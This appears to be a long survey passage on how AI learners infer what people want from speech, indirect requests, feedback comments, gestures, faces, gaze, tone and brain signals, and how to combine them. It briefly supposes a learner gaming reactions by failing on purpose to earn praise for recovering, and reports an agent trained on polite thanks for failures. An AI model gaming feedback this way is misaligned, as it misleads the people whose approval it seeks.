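In the essay's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Bob starts by considering all three objects equally likely and taking the message literally.

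| Message | Literal meaning | Meaning if Alice chose the best message |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle, 100% | Circle, 100% |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle, 100% |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 33% each | Square, 100% |

Bob gets from the second column to the third by working out what Alice would say about each object if she expected him to take her literally. If she has the circle, "round" would make him certain of it, "red" would make him 50% sure and the pipe message 33% sure, so she would say "round". If she has the triangle, "round" would be false, and "red" would make him 50% sure compared with 33% for the pipe message, so she would say "red". If she has the square, only the pipe message is true, so she would use that. So if Alice says "red", she must have the triangle.

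As a formula, this is

P₁(object | message) ∝ P₀(object | message) × P(Alice sends the message | object)

P₀ is the literal reading. The last factor is 1 if no other message would give Alice's object a higher probability under P₀, and 0 otherwise. Bob can repeat the step by assuming Alice expects him to use P₁, but in this example nothing changes after the first round.

The method assumes that Alice and Bob reason the same way and that each knows the other does. Wentworth notes that many other conventions would also be stable. For instance, suppose both understood "red" to mean the circle. Alice would then have to use the pipe message for both the triangle and the square, and Bob would have to guess which she meant. This convention is worse, but neither player could improve it alone, because if Alice said "red" for the triangle, Bob would think she meant the circle.

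Real speakers also don't plan this carefully. Wentworth says that people playing the word game Codenames don't reliably think through several levels of what a clue implies. A learner should therefore predict which message a rough model of a person would choose, not which one a perfect speaker would.

Overestimating how carefully a teacher plans a remark is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose the teacher wants large red balls and says "Good, it's red" because the colour came to mind first. A robot that expects complete explanations will take red to be the whole rule and start collecting small red cubes. A robot that takes the remark literally still has four possible rules to consider, and can find the right one with two more trials. A commenter on the essay mentions research with a similar result, in which interpreting people literally was more robust because it didn't rule out things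 they might have meant.

Wentworth would like an AI system to treat even its own program as a message, so that it could detect when the program differed from what its designers intended. If the program and its model of people started out close enough to right, the system could correct the remaining errors. But a system that can reinterpret everything has no fixed rule to fall back on if it starts too far off. Wentworth says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment". Designers would still need a good enough model of a person. They would also need a way to point a system at human values, which is the biggest obstacle.

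### Polite requests and polite complaints

People often make requests indirectly. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, and "This soup needs salt" is literally an opinion. In *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), 36 people worked with a robot to build a structure from foam bricks, sort cubes and polish a block. The robot acted on what people meant in one half of the group, while in the other half it took their words literally and acted only on direct orders. When someone in the second half asked "Can you move it to here please?", the robot answered that it could but did not move.

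People who worked with the robot that understood indirect requests rated the teamwork as smoother and the robot as more trustworthy and more human. They also felt more strongly that they shared a goal with it. Two researchers secretly controlled the robot's arm and speech, so the study shows how much people value being understood but doesn't test whether a robot can understand indirect requests on its own. Interviews suggested that indirect requests don't suit every task, and that using them in the wrong situation could reduce trust.

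Politeness was the most common reason people gave for speaking indirectly, and it affects feedback too. "Could you try a red one next time?" contains no criticism, but the teacher probably didn't want the block the robot just picked up. A learner that measures only sentiment would miss this.

Kongsilp tested how well language models read such reactions, as part of the experiments with a small model that trains every night on its own work. A larger model wrote thousands of user reactions of particular kinds, such as polite dissatisfaction, and then classified them. It read about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had written them itself. (Sarcasm is especially hard to recognise in text, which has no tone of voice.)

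A few such mistakes could ruin the learner. In one set of experiments, the small model shopped online for simulated users who reacted more like real people. One user wanted loafers in size 6.5, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The program that read users' reactions gave this message the highest possible score, so the failed attempt became a training example. In three runs out of five, the learner trained on one to three failed attempts with polite goodbyes like this on its first night, almost stopped buying, and never recovered.

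Kongsilp's next version of the program first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, if so, whether the verdict was good or bad. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, down from 15.8%. The test slightly favoured the new version, because the guide used to label its training data contained a goodbye almost identical to the one about the loafers. The new version also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements that a result was fine, down from 70%.

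With this version, four of the five learners performed about as well for two weeks as one that saw the true outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, although the examples they trained on were still mostly real successes. Kongsilp suggests there were too few examples. A program that waits for a clear verdict makes fewer mistakes but discards most of what people say.

### How much does an explanation help?

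Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared a bare "no" with an explanation in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They deliberately damaged good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command that deleted inactive users, so that it deleted every user. They then asked a large and a small language model to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of feedback.

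| Feedback | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| There is a mistake | 90% | 60% |
| What the mistake is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Telling each model only that a mistake existed gave about a third of the benefit of full instructions. For the small model, explaining how to fix the mistake added the most beyond that. These gains are for ideal feedback, because the model that wrote each comment had also damaged the answer, so it had exact information about what was wrong.

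With comments from real conversations, the large model resolved 89% of the problems users had raised, compared with 70% without the comments. The small model resolved 53% with them and 26% without. These results are less certain because an AI judge decided whether each problem was solved, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, although the two had agreed well on the damaged answers.

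The researchers then took damaged answers that the large model had fixed only with feedback, and showed an AI judge each one alongside its corrected version. The judge preferred the corrected version just 55% of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. Models seem to have trouble recognising corrections they couldn't have made themselves. If so, a company can't replace its users' comments with a model's judgement, because the comments contain information the model lacks.

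Users can supply that information only if they have it themselves, unlike the customers who thanked Kongsilp's agent for its failures.

### From a reply to a lesson

Many training methods reduce a comment to a number before the model learns from it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one comment calling an answer redundant but correct and another calling an answer compact but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, although they call for opposite changes. A comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no obvious score.

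Their method keeps the words. During training, the model sees a request together with the comment that an answer received, and learns to produce that answer. If training succeeds, the model follows Bayes' rule, with the possible answers as its hypotheses:

P(answer | request, comment) ∝ P(answer | request) × P(comment | request, answer)

To get a good answer to a new request, someone adds the comment they would like to be able to make, such as "correct, efficient and compact". The model then tends to produce answers that would probably receive that comment. The model can learn from mixed reviews because it may combine the correctness praised in one with the brevity praised in another. In early experiments, the method matched or beat strong methods that used numerical rewards.

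But if users often thank an agent for failures, asking this model for an answer that earns thanks will produce some of those failures.

A reply also has to be separated into its parts. A user who asked for a short explanation of inflation might write: "That's too long and the date is wrong. Could you compare it to cooking? Also, write me a poem about my cat." *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts such remarks by comparing each one with the original request. A demand is a "fix" if every fully acceptable answer would have to meet it, as with the correct date and the length. It is a "spec", short for specialisation, if only some acceptable answers would meet it, as with the cooking comparison. The request for a poem counts as "null" because the model can't learn anything from it about explaining inflation.

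The distinction determines how widely the model should apply the lesson. It should get dates right for everybody, but it shouldn't compare everything to cooking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a similar case, in which somebody asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model has good reason to change that person's recipe, but little reason to make everyone's recipes vegan.

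One of the models that Li and colleagues tested classified 19% of comments from real conversations as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as null. Their system trains the model's normal behaviour on the fixes alone, while a separate component learns from the specs when to suggest a refinement. This system raised another model's average score on a set of new tasks from 49.8 to 53.2. Training the normal behaviour on both fixes and specs raised it only to 51.1.

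The same study suggests caution about results from simulated users. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, informative about the problem and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four conditions for 97% of tasks, and real feedback for 50%. The gap was almost as large when they compared similar kinds of task. A method that learns well from simulated comments may therefore get much less useful information from real users.

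### Is language necessary?

*The linguistic blind spot of value aligned agency* argues that a system can't fully share people's values unless it can communicate with them in language. Aligning a system with someone's values requires passing information between the two, and more complex values require a more robust way to pass it. Language is uniquely robust, so a system needs it to align with sufficiently complex values.

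The argument concerns only complex values, so dolphins that learn from whistles and fish don't refute it. The amount of information doesn't settle the question either, because a patient teacher could in principle convey a great deal with a button.

The difficulty lies in choosing the questions. The block robot asks a question by picking up a block, so it can't find out whether the teacher would want a door unlocked during a fire unless there is a fire. A sentence, a picture or a simulation could represent the fire in advance. For example, the teacher could watch a simulated fire and press the button when the door opens. The robot needs some way to represent situations that haven't happened, and language is the most convenient one people have. A defender of the argument could reply that any system of pictures able to represent every situation would itself be a language, but that saves the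 conclusion only by making it true by definition.

The argument also raises a worry about circularity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that understanding language is as hard as building human-level AI. If he is right, and alignment requires language, then designers would have to build human-level AI before they could fully align it. But the paper also holds that they have to solve alignment before they can control such a system.

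This circularity is less of a problem if understanding comes in degrees. The small model in the experiment with damaged answers was far from human-level, but it fixed many more errors when given an explanation. A learner could begin with partial understanding and improve it through correction, much as Wentworth hopes. The problem remains for any wish that only a human-level system could understand, because designers would have to build the system before they could explain the wish to it.

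## What do gestures, faces, gaze and tone of voice add?

A gesture can show a learner which object a person means, and a face or voice can reveal how the person feels about what the learner just did. These signals are plentiful and take the person little or no effort. But the learner has to work out what each signal was about, as well as whether it was positive or negative.

People give some signals deliberately, such as pointing, nodding or a thumbs up, and others unintentionally, such as a frown, a glance or a tense voice. The learner can interpret a deliberate signal as it would words, by working out what the teacher was trying to convey, but for an unintentional one it has to work out the cause. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, in *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, warn against simply treating gaze as implicit and speech as explicit. They give the example of applause, which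 expresses approval but can also imply that an event is over.

### Pointing at a block

Suppose one block of each of the eight kinds is on the table, and the teacher points at the large red ball. If the robot thought the teacher was equally likely to point at any block, the gesture carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the teacher points at random to one of the blocks that fit the rule, on average two of those bits are about the rule, and the third reflects the teacher's choice among suitable blocks. Two bits is still more than the 0.88 bits the robot expected from its first trial with the button, and the robot gets them without picking anything up.

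Pointing also makes narrow rules more likely. A teacher who wants only large red balls has to point at this block, while a teacher who would accept any of the eight blocks points at it one time in eight. The probability of "large red balls only" is therefore 30% after pointing, compared with 12.5% after a press for the same block.

These figures apply only if pointing means "this one". The teacher may instead mean "look here", perhaps because the ball is about to roll off the table, or "not that one". If the robot considers all three meanings equally likely, its probability that the teacher would accept a large red ball rises only from 30% to 43%. A word or two from the teacher would make the meaning clear. A nod is less ambiguous, but it can mean "go on" as well as "yes", as a press can.

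The robot also has to see where the finger is pointing. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026), five people answered questions about first-person videos of pointing and got 95.9% right, while the best AI model got 68.1%. If a robot picked the right block out of eight 68% of the time, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven, it would get about 1.2 bits from the gesture, instead of the 3 bits it would get if it were always right.

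*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (2026) examined 400 mistakes by two models. The most common mistakes were choosing an object right beside the finger and ignoring the gesture. *Beyond Language* (2026) found that models did much worse with pointing alone than with pointing and words.

### Learning what a face means

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from people's faces without asking them to teach. They first learned how people react when the task is known, then used those patterns to infer a task from reactions alone.

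In the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid each person in proportion to the taxi's score, so they could reasonably assume that everyone wanted it to do well. The participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but not that a program would learn from them.

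Software extracted the movements of each person's head and facial muscles from the video. A neural network then learned to estimate, from the movements around the time of each event, whether the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. The same approach could estimate other facts about the task, such as whether an action was the best one available, or the action's advantage, which COACH assumes people's feedback resembles. The network's input described only the person, not the taxi, so the researchers could also use the network for other tasks.

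To infer the rewards from someone's reactions, the program considers all six ways of ranking the three kinds of object and applies Bayes' rule:

P(ranking | event, reaction) ∝ P(ranking) × P(event | reaction, ranking)

If the taxi hits a roadblock and the person watching looks delighted, the rankings with roadblocks at the top gain probability.

On episodes left out of training, the program ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The task was difficult even for people. When six of the researchers watched recordings in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, only one ranked the objects significantly better than chance.

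The program then controlled the taxi while ten new people watched, and updated its estimates of the reward from their live reactions. It earned more than random driving in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving.

Finally, Cui and colleagues tested the same network on reactions to a robot arm that sorted rubbish. The arm earned 2 points for recycling a can and lost 1 for recycling anything else. The researchers kept only the network's estimate of whether a reaction was positive or negative, and averaged it over each of eight prepared performances to rank them. The ranking scored 0.70, where guessing averages 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

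The task was new, but all 14 people had also watched the taxi, and the score of 0.70 came from pooling their reactions. They also had money at stake and little else to look at, unlike someone at home with a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Natural faces and acted ones

People make clearer facial expressions when they believe a learner is using them as feedback. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recorded 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72. The visitors pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones to train a TAMER learner to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also train the learner, although it used only the key presses. Some also saw a leaderboard that compared their learner with those of family or friends in the same room.

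Afterwards, a neural network used the two seconds of video around each press to predict which key the visitor had pressed. The researchers tested it only on people whose faces were not in its training data.

| Told that faces would count | Leaderboard | Correct guesses | Approximate bits per reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | 70% | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 73% | 0.16 |
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 0.24 |

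The last column assumes that the two keys are equally common and equally hard to guess. On these figures, a learner would need about 13 reactions from the first group to gain one bit of information, and about four from the last group. The visitors in the last group were partly acting, so their expressions were closer to deliberate signals than to involuntary ones.

Li and colleagues then trained learners in simulation, replacing the recorded presses with the network's guesses. For the first three groups, the guesses worked only a little better than random feedback. For the last group, the learners scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 if every guess had been right.

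The simulation also avoided a major difficulty, because the network only had to judge faces at moments when a visitor had pressed a key. Without the keys, a learner would also have to decide which expressions were reactions to the game.

### What faces add to a questionnaire

Even when people answer questions, their faces may add information. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, recorded 194 people playing two games of Space Invaders with a computer partner. The partner came over to help before it had shot all its own enemies in one game, and only afterward in the other. After each game, the players rated their partner on qualities such as helpfulness and competence.

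The researchers then tried to predict which partner each player preferred, or whether the player had no preference. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Simple guessing strategies scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

| Information used | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.52 |
| Survey answers, face and head movements | 0.56 |
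| Survey answers, face and head movements, events in the game | 0.60 |

Face and head movements improved the scores of three of the four prediction methods and lowered the fourth's from 0.50 to 0.47. The true benefit may be smaller than the table shows, because the researchers reported the best of several versions for each combination and tried many more versions with face and head movements than without. The survey also asked how much players liked each partner's behaviour, which is close to asking for their preference, so faces may be more useful to a learner that can't get such answers.

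### Why not count smiles?

Giving a robot a point for each smile and taking one away for each frown repeats the mistake of adding up button presses. Smiles make the mistake worse because people also smile when things go wrong.

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. It served 49 people and made 43 errors, some of which the researchers had programmed, such as brewing without a cup. People reacted to 98% of the errors, but they also reacted to many other things.

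| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

A smile in this hallway was poor evidence that the robot was doing well. The two columns also cover different lengths of time. A first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds and a whole interaction more than five minutes, so smiles may have been more common per minute around errors. A grimace or an attempt to help was much more informative, but a robot that counted only smiles and frowns would miss the attempt to help.

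Three of the seven people who came back also reacted to improvement, saying things like "oh it worked this time" or giving a thumbs up when the robot succeeded at something it had previously got wrong. A robot that sought such reactions could get more of them by failing now and then, much as Cederborg's learner gained by making a mess and cleaning it up.

The first visible reaction also came late, an average of 19 seconds after an error, and the delay varied widely. If the block robot picked up a block every ten seconds, it could easily link a frown to the wrong block.

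A learner that treats reactions as evidence can handle these problems if it has a good model of how people react. The model could include, for example, that people smile with relief when a robot recovers from an error.

### What is the teacher looking at?

Gaze can tell a learner which reactions to count. Suppose a teacher who is watching the block robot frowns after 60% of wrong picks and 10% of right ones. When the teacher is reading something on a phone, they frown 20% of the time whatever the robot does. If right and wrong picks are equally common and the teacher is watching half the time, a frown means that the pick was wrong with a probability of

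- 86% if the robot can see that the teacher is watching it;
- 50% if it can see that the teacher is looking at the phone;
- 73% if it can't tell.

This matters because people used their phones in 38% of the interactions with the coffee robot. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze to find out what people are reacting to, and giving more weight to reactions that several members of a group share, since one person's frown is more likely to have an unrelated cause.

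But AI models often can't tell where someone is looking. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested whether people and models could tell which object a person in a picture was looking at. With four objects to choose from, people were right 76% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and a program built to follow gaze was right 47% of the time. Newer general models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so its score doesn't show the limit of what AI can do.

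### Tone of voice

Tone can reverse the meaning of a word. Suppose a teacher says "great" sincerely after 60% of right actions and sarcastically after 20% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions are equally common, then judging by the word alone, there is a 75% chance that the action was right. Now suppose the teacher's voice is flat in 10% of the sincere cases and 80% of the sarcastic ones. If the voice is flat, the chance falls to 27%.

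*UUBench* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a speaker who calls a friend's move abroad "a great opportunity for her" in a low, quiet voice, with lowered eyes. The speaker may want someone to acknowledge that they are sad about it. The researchers showed nine conversational animated characters 216 short videos of people talking. An AI judge then rated, from −3 to +3, how well each reply addressed what the person conveyed through each kind of signal.

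Eight of the nine systems averaged above zero for the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, with the highest at 0.67. All nine averaged below zero for faces, gaze, head movements and gestures, between −0.35 and −0.02. All these averages are close to zero, the rating for an ordinary reply when no special response is needed. Pan and colleagues have not yet systematically compared the judge's ratings with people's. Also, because the test measured replies, a system could recognise sadness and still score poorly by responding to it badly.

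### Signals from the brain

Brain signals are faster than facial expressions and harder to control. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews research on using them to train learning programs. When someone notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*, which has a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. A program can learn to recognise this pattern from labelled examples, whereas CURSOR, the program that searched for a face someone had in mind, started with no information about what the responses meant.

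The pattern can be hard to find in a single recording, because other brain activity and electrical noise overlap with it. Poole and Lee illustrate its shape by averaging 185 responses from one person. People also produce it after their own mistakes, so a robot that detected it would still need to determine whose mistake caused it.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles using a reward based on people's brain signals. It did significantly better than with a sparse reward and about as well as with a detailed reward designed for the task. Brain signals could therefore replace careful reward design in this simulation, but people must wear equipment to record them.

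### Have newer models solved the problem?

Natural reactions still aren't easy to read, even with newer models, partly because people often don't show what they think. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 40 people as a robot explained recipes to them. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each remark, the person pressed a button to mark whether it was a mistake, so the researchers knew which mistakes people had noticed.

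They then trained several models to detect these mistakes from people's faces. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random exchange with a mistake above a random exchange without one. The best model scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The same method scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion that showed clearly on the face.

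Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and did no better. They judged 56% correctly on average, less than the 70% they would have scored by answering "no mistake" every time. Janssens and colleagues suggest that having a button may have made people less likely to show their reactions, in which case adding one feedback channel could weaken another.

This result is consistent with people reacting to nearly every error by the coffee robot. Stiber and colleagues could see when the robot made an error and look for a reaction then, whereas the models and human judges in the recipe study saw only the person. A dropped coffee capsule is also easier to react to than an irrelevant remark.

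Programs recognise a person's reactions better when they have trained on that person. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025), models trained on one person's face detected that person's reactions to errors with about 93% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 74% when the models trained on reactions to a robot's first error and were tested on reactions to later ones, so a person's reactions may change as errors accumulate. In *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues used a camera worn around the neck, and their system also worked especially well on people it had trained on.

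*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to tell from webcam videos whether a stranger was watching something go wrong. The organisers' model did barely better than chance. It did only slightly better on a second task, which was to tell whether people expected a scene to end badly. Three teams entered, and each beat the organisers' model on at least one task.

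EMPATHIC and the museum study are good evidence that faces carry information about a task. But both relied on favourable conditions, such as money at stake or a key press that marked the moment to examine, so neither shows that a robot could learn what a stranger wants from their face in ordinary conditions.

### Body language across cultures

A program can be about as accurate as people but make different mistakes. In Tohoku University's *Friend or Foe?* (2026), 80 performers from Japan and Taiwan acted out friendly or hostile intentions towards an imaginary alien that knew no human language or culture. Then 77 observers from Japan, Taiwan and China judged all 160 performances.

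Observers from the three places largely agreed with one another (correlations above 0.79). An AI model that analyses body movement identified the performers' intentions with 69% accuracy, but its judgments correlated at only 0.26 with people's. It tended to miss hostility that involved little movement, such as standing still with crossed arms and turning slightly away. The researchers tested only one model of this kind, so larger models trained on many kinds of data might match people's judgments more closely.

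A robot with this weakness would notice a teacher who throws a block across the room but might miss one who quietly folds their arms.

Culture also mattered. The Japanese performers' hostile movements contained about a tenth as much motion energy as the Taiwanese performers'. Japanese observers recognised them 76% of the time, compared with 69% for Taiwanese observers and 65% for Chinese ones. A robot that had learned from Taiwanese performers might mistake a Japanese teacher's irritation for calm. Cui and colleagues warn that a face-reading system may likewise work badly for groups that are rare in its training data, and they suggest training it for particular users.

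### Knowing that the robot is watching

Once people know that a robot learns from their faces, they can make expressions deliberately to give it feedback. The museum visitors did this by exaggerating theirs, which made them easier to read. But this takes effort, and Li and colleagues left out a practice round because they feared that visitors would get tired of making faces.

People can also mislead a robot with their faces. Cui and colleagues imagine someone manipulating a hospital robot that is learning to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. To guard against this, the robot would have to allow for the possibility that a scowl might be deliberate.

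If people don't know that a robot is learning from their faces, their reactions may be more natural, but they haven't agreed to teach it. Facial reactions are also harder to withhold than button presses. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) describes a system that reads a user's facial expressions and passes them to a chatbot without the user doing anything. In a preliminary test with five people, conversations with the system stayed coherent. Cui and colleagues warn that companies or campaigns could use similar technology to study people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, then make the messages more persuasive.

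Stiber and colleagues marked the coffee robot's recording area with tape and put up signs about the cameras. Customers gave their consent on a screen before ordering. The camera that detected people approaching stored no video, and the researchers left out what passers-by said. A robot that moves around a home has no fixed recording area to mark, and guests may never see a consent screen.

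## How should a learner combine several kinds of feedback?

A learner should treat every signal as evidence about the same task and multiply the signals' likelihoods if their errors are independent. It also needs a realistic model of what else the teacher could have done and how often the teacher makes mistakes. If it is badly wrong about either, it can infer the opposite of what the teacher wants.

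### Every signal as a choice

A press, a push on the arm and a flick of the off switch have no common unit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give them one by treating each signal as a choice from a set of options, where people choose an option more often the better its consequences are:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

C is the set of options the teacher had, and c is the one they chose. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ (psi), called the *grounding*, translates an option into robot behaviour, because a reward function r can score behaviour but not a button press. β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When β is 0, the teacher chooses at random, and when it is very high, they always choose the best option.

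| Signal | What the teacher could have done | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Press "good" or "bad" | Good: what the robot did. Bad: what the teacher expected it to do |
| Correction | Push the arm in any direction, by any amount | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the point where the push put the arm |
| Switching off | Switch the robot off or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the whole planned path |

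Suppose the block robot is about to put a blue cube in the box when the teacher switches it off. Standing still is worth 0 points, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to the cube being worth −2 or +2. With β at 1, the teacher would switch the robot off 88% of the time if the cube were worth −2, and 12% of the time if it were worth +2. Being switched off therefore raises the robot's probability that the teacher doesn't want blue cubes from 50% to 88%, even though the cube never reached the box.

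The press works the same way, except that the teacher compares the block with what they expected. For a block worth 3 points, the chance of "good" is 88% if the teacher expected one worth 1 point and 27% if they expected one worth 4. This fits the finding that people praised or criticised the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

The timing of a correction can also be informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns each correction into two kinds of comparison. The first compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced. The second compares the robot's actions leading up to the correction with one another, since the person tolerated some of them before stepping in.

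Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to evidence that people give unintentionally. If the shoes by the front door are in a neat row, somebody made an effort to arrange them, so a robot should probably not kick them aside.

When a teacher can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also evidence. If the teacher can only switch the robot off and does so, the robot's plan was probably worse than standing still. If the teacher could also have nudged the arm but still switched the robot off, the paths a nudge would have produced were probably worse than standing still too.

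### When can the likelihoods be multiplied?

For several signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the separate likelihoods, each with its own options and its own β:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

This is correct if the signals are *conditionally independent* given the reward function. That means that if the learner already knew what the teacher wanted, one signal would not help it predict another.

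Suppose the robot puts a block in the box and assigns a probability of 0.5 to this being a success. The teacher then presses the button, which is four times as likely after a success as after a failure. The odds of success become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. The teacher also smiles, which is three times as likely after a success. If the smile and the press are independent given the outcome, the odds become 12 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.92. But if the teacher smiles only because pressing the button is fun, the smile adds no information and the probability stays at 0.80.

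The robot can tell these cases apart using blocks whose outcome it already knows. If smiles are as common with mistaken presses as with correct ones, the robot should ignore a smile that comes with a press.

A press and a smile usually overlap partly as evidence, because both depend on what the teacher thinks happened. Suppose the teacher misjudges one block in ten and the robot starts from even odds. Presses, smiles and nods about a single block can then never justify more than 90% confidence, because at most they show for certain what the teacher thinks. A robot that multiplied the odds for a press (4 to 1), a smile (3 to 1) and a nod (3 to 1) would count the same judgment three times and reach 36 to 1, or 97%.

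The learner can fix this by modeling the teacher's belief separately, as Lang and Forré propose, and treating all the teacher's signals as dependent on it. The customers who thanked Kongsilp's agent for its failures would probably also have smiled at it and given it five stars. Checking the database would have given new evidence, because its contents didn't depend on what the customers believed.

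### One reward model for four kinds of feedback

An exact calculation over all reward functions is too slow for most tasks. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, approximate it with neural networks that learn from four kinds of feedback at once. Each kind has its own likelihood:

- **Comparisons.** The teacher picks the better of two stretches of behaviour more reliably the further apart their total rewards are.
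- **Demonstrations.** Each step is a choice among the available actions, and the teacher favours actions that lead to more reward in the long run.
- **Ratings.** The teacher's impression is the total reward plus some noise, and thresholds divide impressions into scores. An impression between the third and fourth thresholds gets a 4. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.
- **Stops.** The teacher becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes pile up.

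The stop model is the least familiar of these. At each step, if the teacher hasn't yet intervened,

P(stop now) = 1 − exp(−λ × shortfall)

The shortfall is the sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available, with older mistakes counting less. The number λ (lambda) measures how strict the teacher is. With λ at 0.5, the teacher has a 39% chance of stopping a run with a shortfall of 1 and a 78% chance of stopping one with a shortfall of 3. A run that the teacher allows to finish is therefore also evidence, because it suggests that the shortfall was small.

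All four likelihoods share one reward model, a network that estimates the reward for an action in a given situation, with a margin of uncertainty. A second network estimates the long-run value of each action, which the learner needs for demonstrations and stops. Training adjusts the networks to make all the observed feedback as probable as possible, while keeping the rewards close to the prior and the two networks consistent with each other. The designer doesn't have to decide by hand whether one demonstration should count for as much as 25 comparisons, but still has to choose how noisy each kind of feedback is or let the learner estimate it.

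Baur and colleagues tested this on three small grid worlds and three standard control problems. In the table, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is the score of a learner trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
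| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a double pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

In the grids, each kind of feedback left out different information. A demonstration made the rewards along its path clear but left most of the map uncertain. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, and stops identified the dangerous squares but not where to go.

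The combined learner in the last column also had more feedback, because it received everything that the other four received separately. When Baur and colleagues gave every learner the same total number of signals, the advantage on the grids disappeared. The learner with all four kinds scored 62, 53 and 46, while one with only demonstrations and ratings scored 99 and 88 on the first two grids. On the control problems, all four kinds together still came close to the best single kind. The equal-signal comparison isn't quite fair either, because it counts a whole demonstration as one signal, the same as a rating.

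Computer programs produced all the feedback, using nearly the same formulas that the learner used to interpret it. Errors in one kind of feedback were also unrelated to errors in the others. The results therefore show that joint inference works when its assumptions are close to the truth, but not how well it works when a person makes the same mistake in every kind of feedback.

### Merging separate models

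A simpler approach is to train one reward model for each kind of feedback and average their predictions. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* with six kinds of simulated feedback, including corrections and descriptions of what is good or bad. They tested a plain average and one that gave less weight to models whose predictions were uncertain.

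The merged model's results depended on the task. It matched the best single kind of feedback on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combining a few well-chosen kinds worked better than combining all six.

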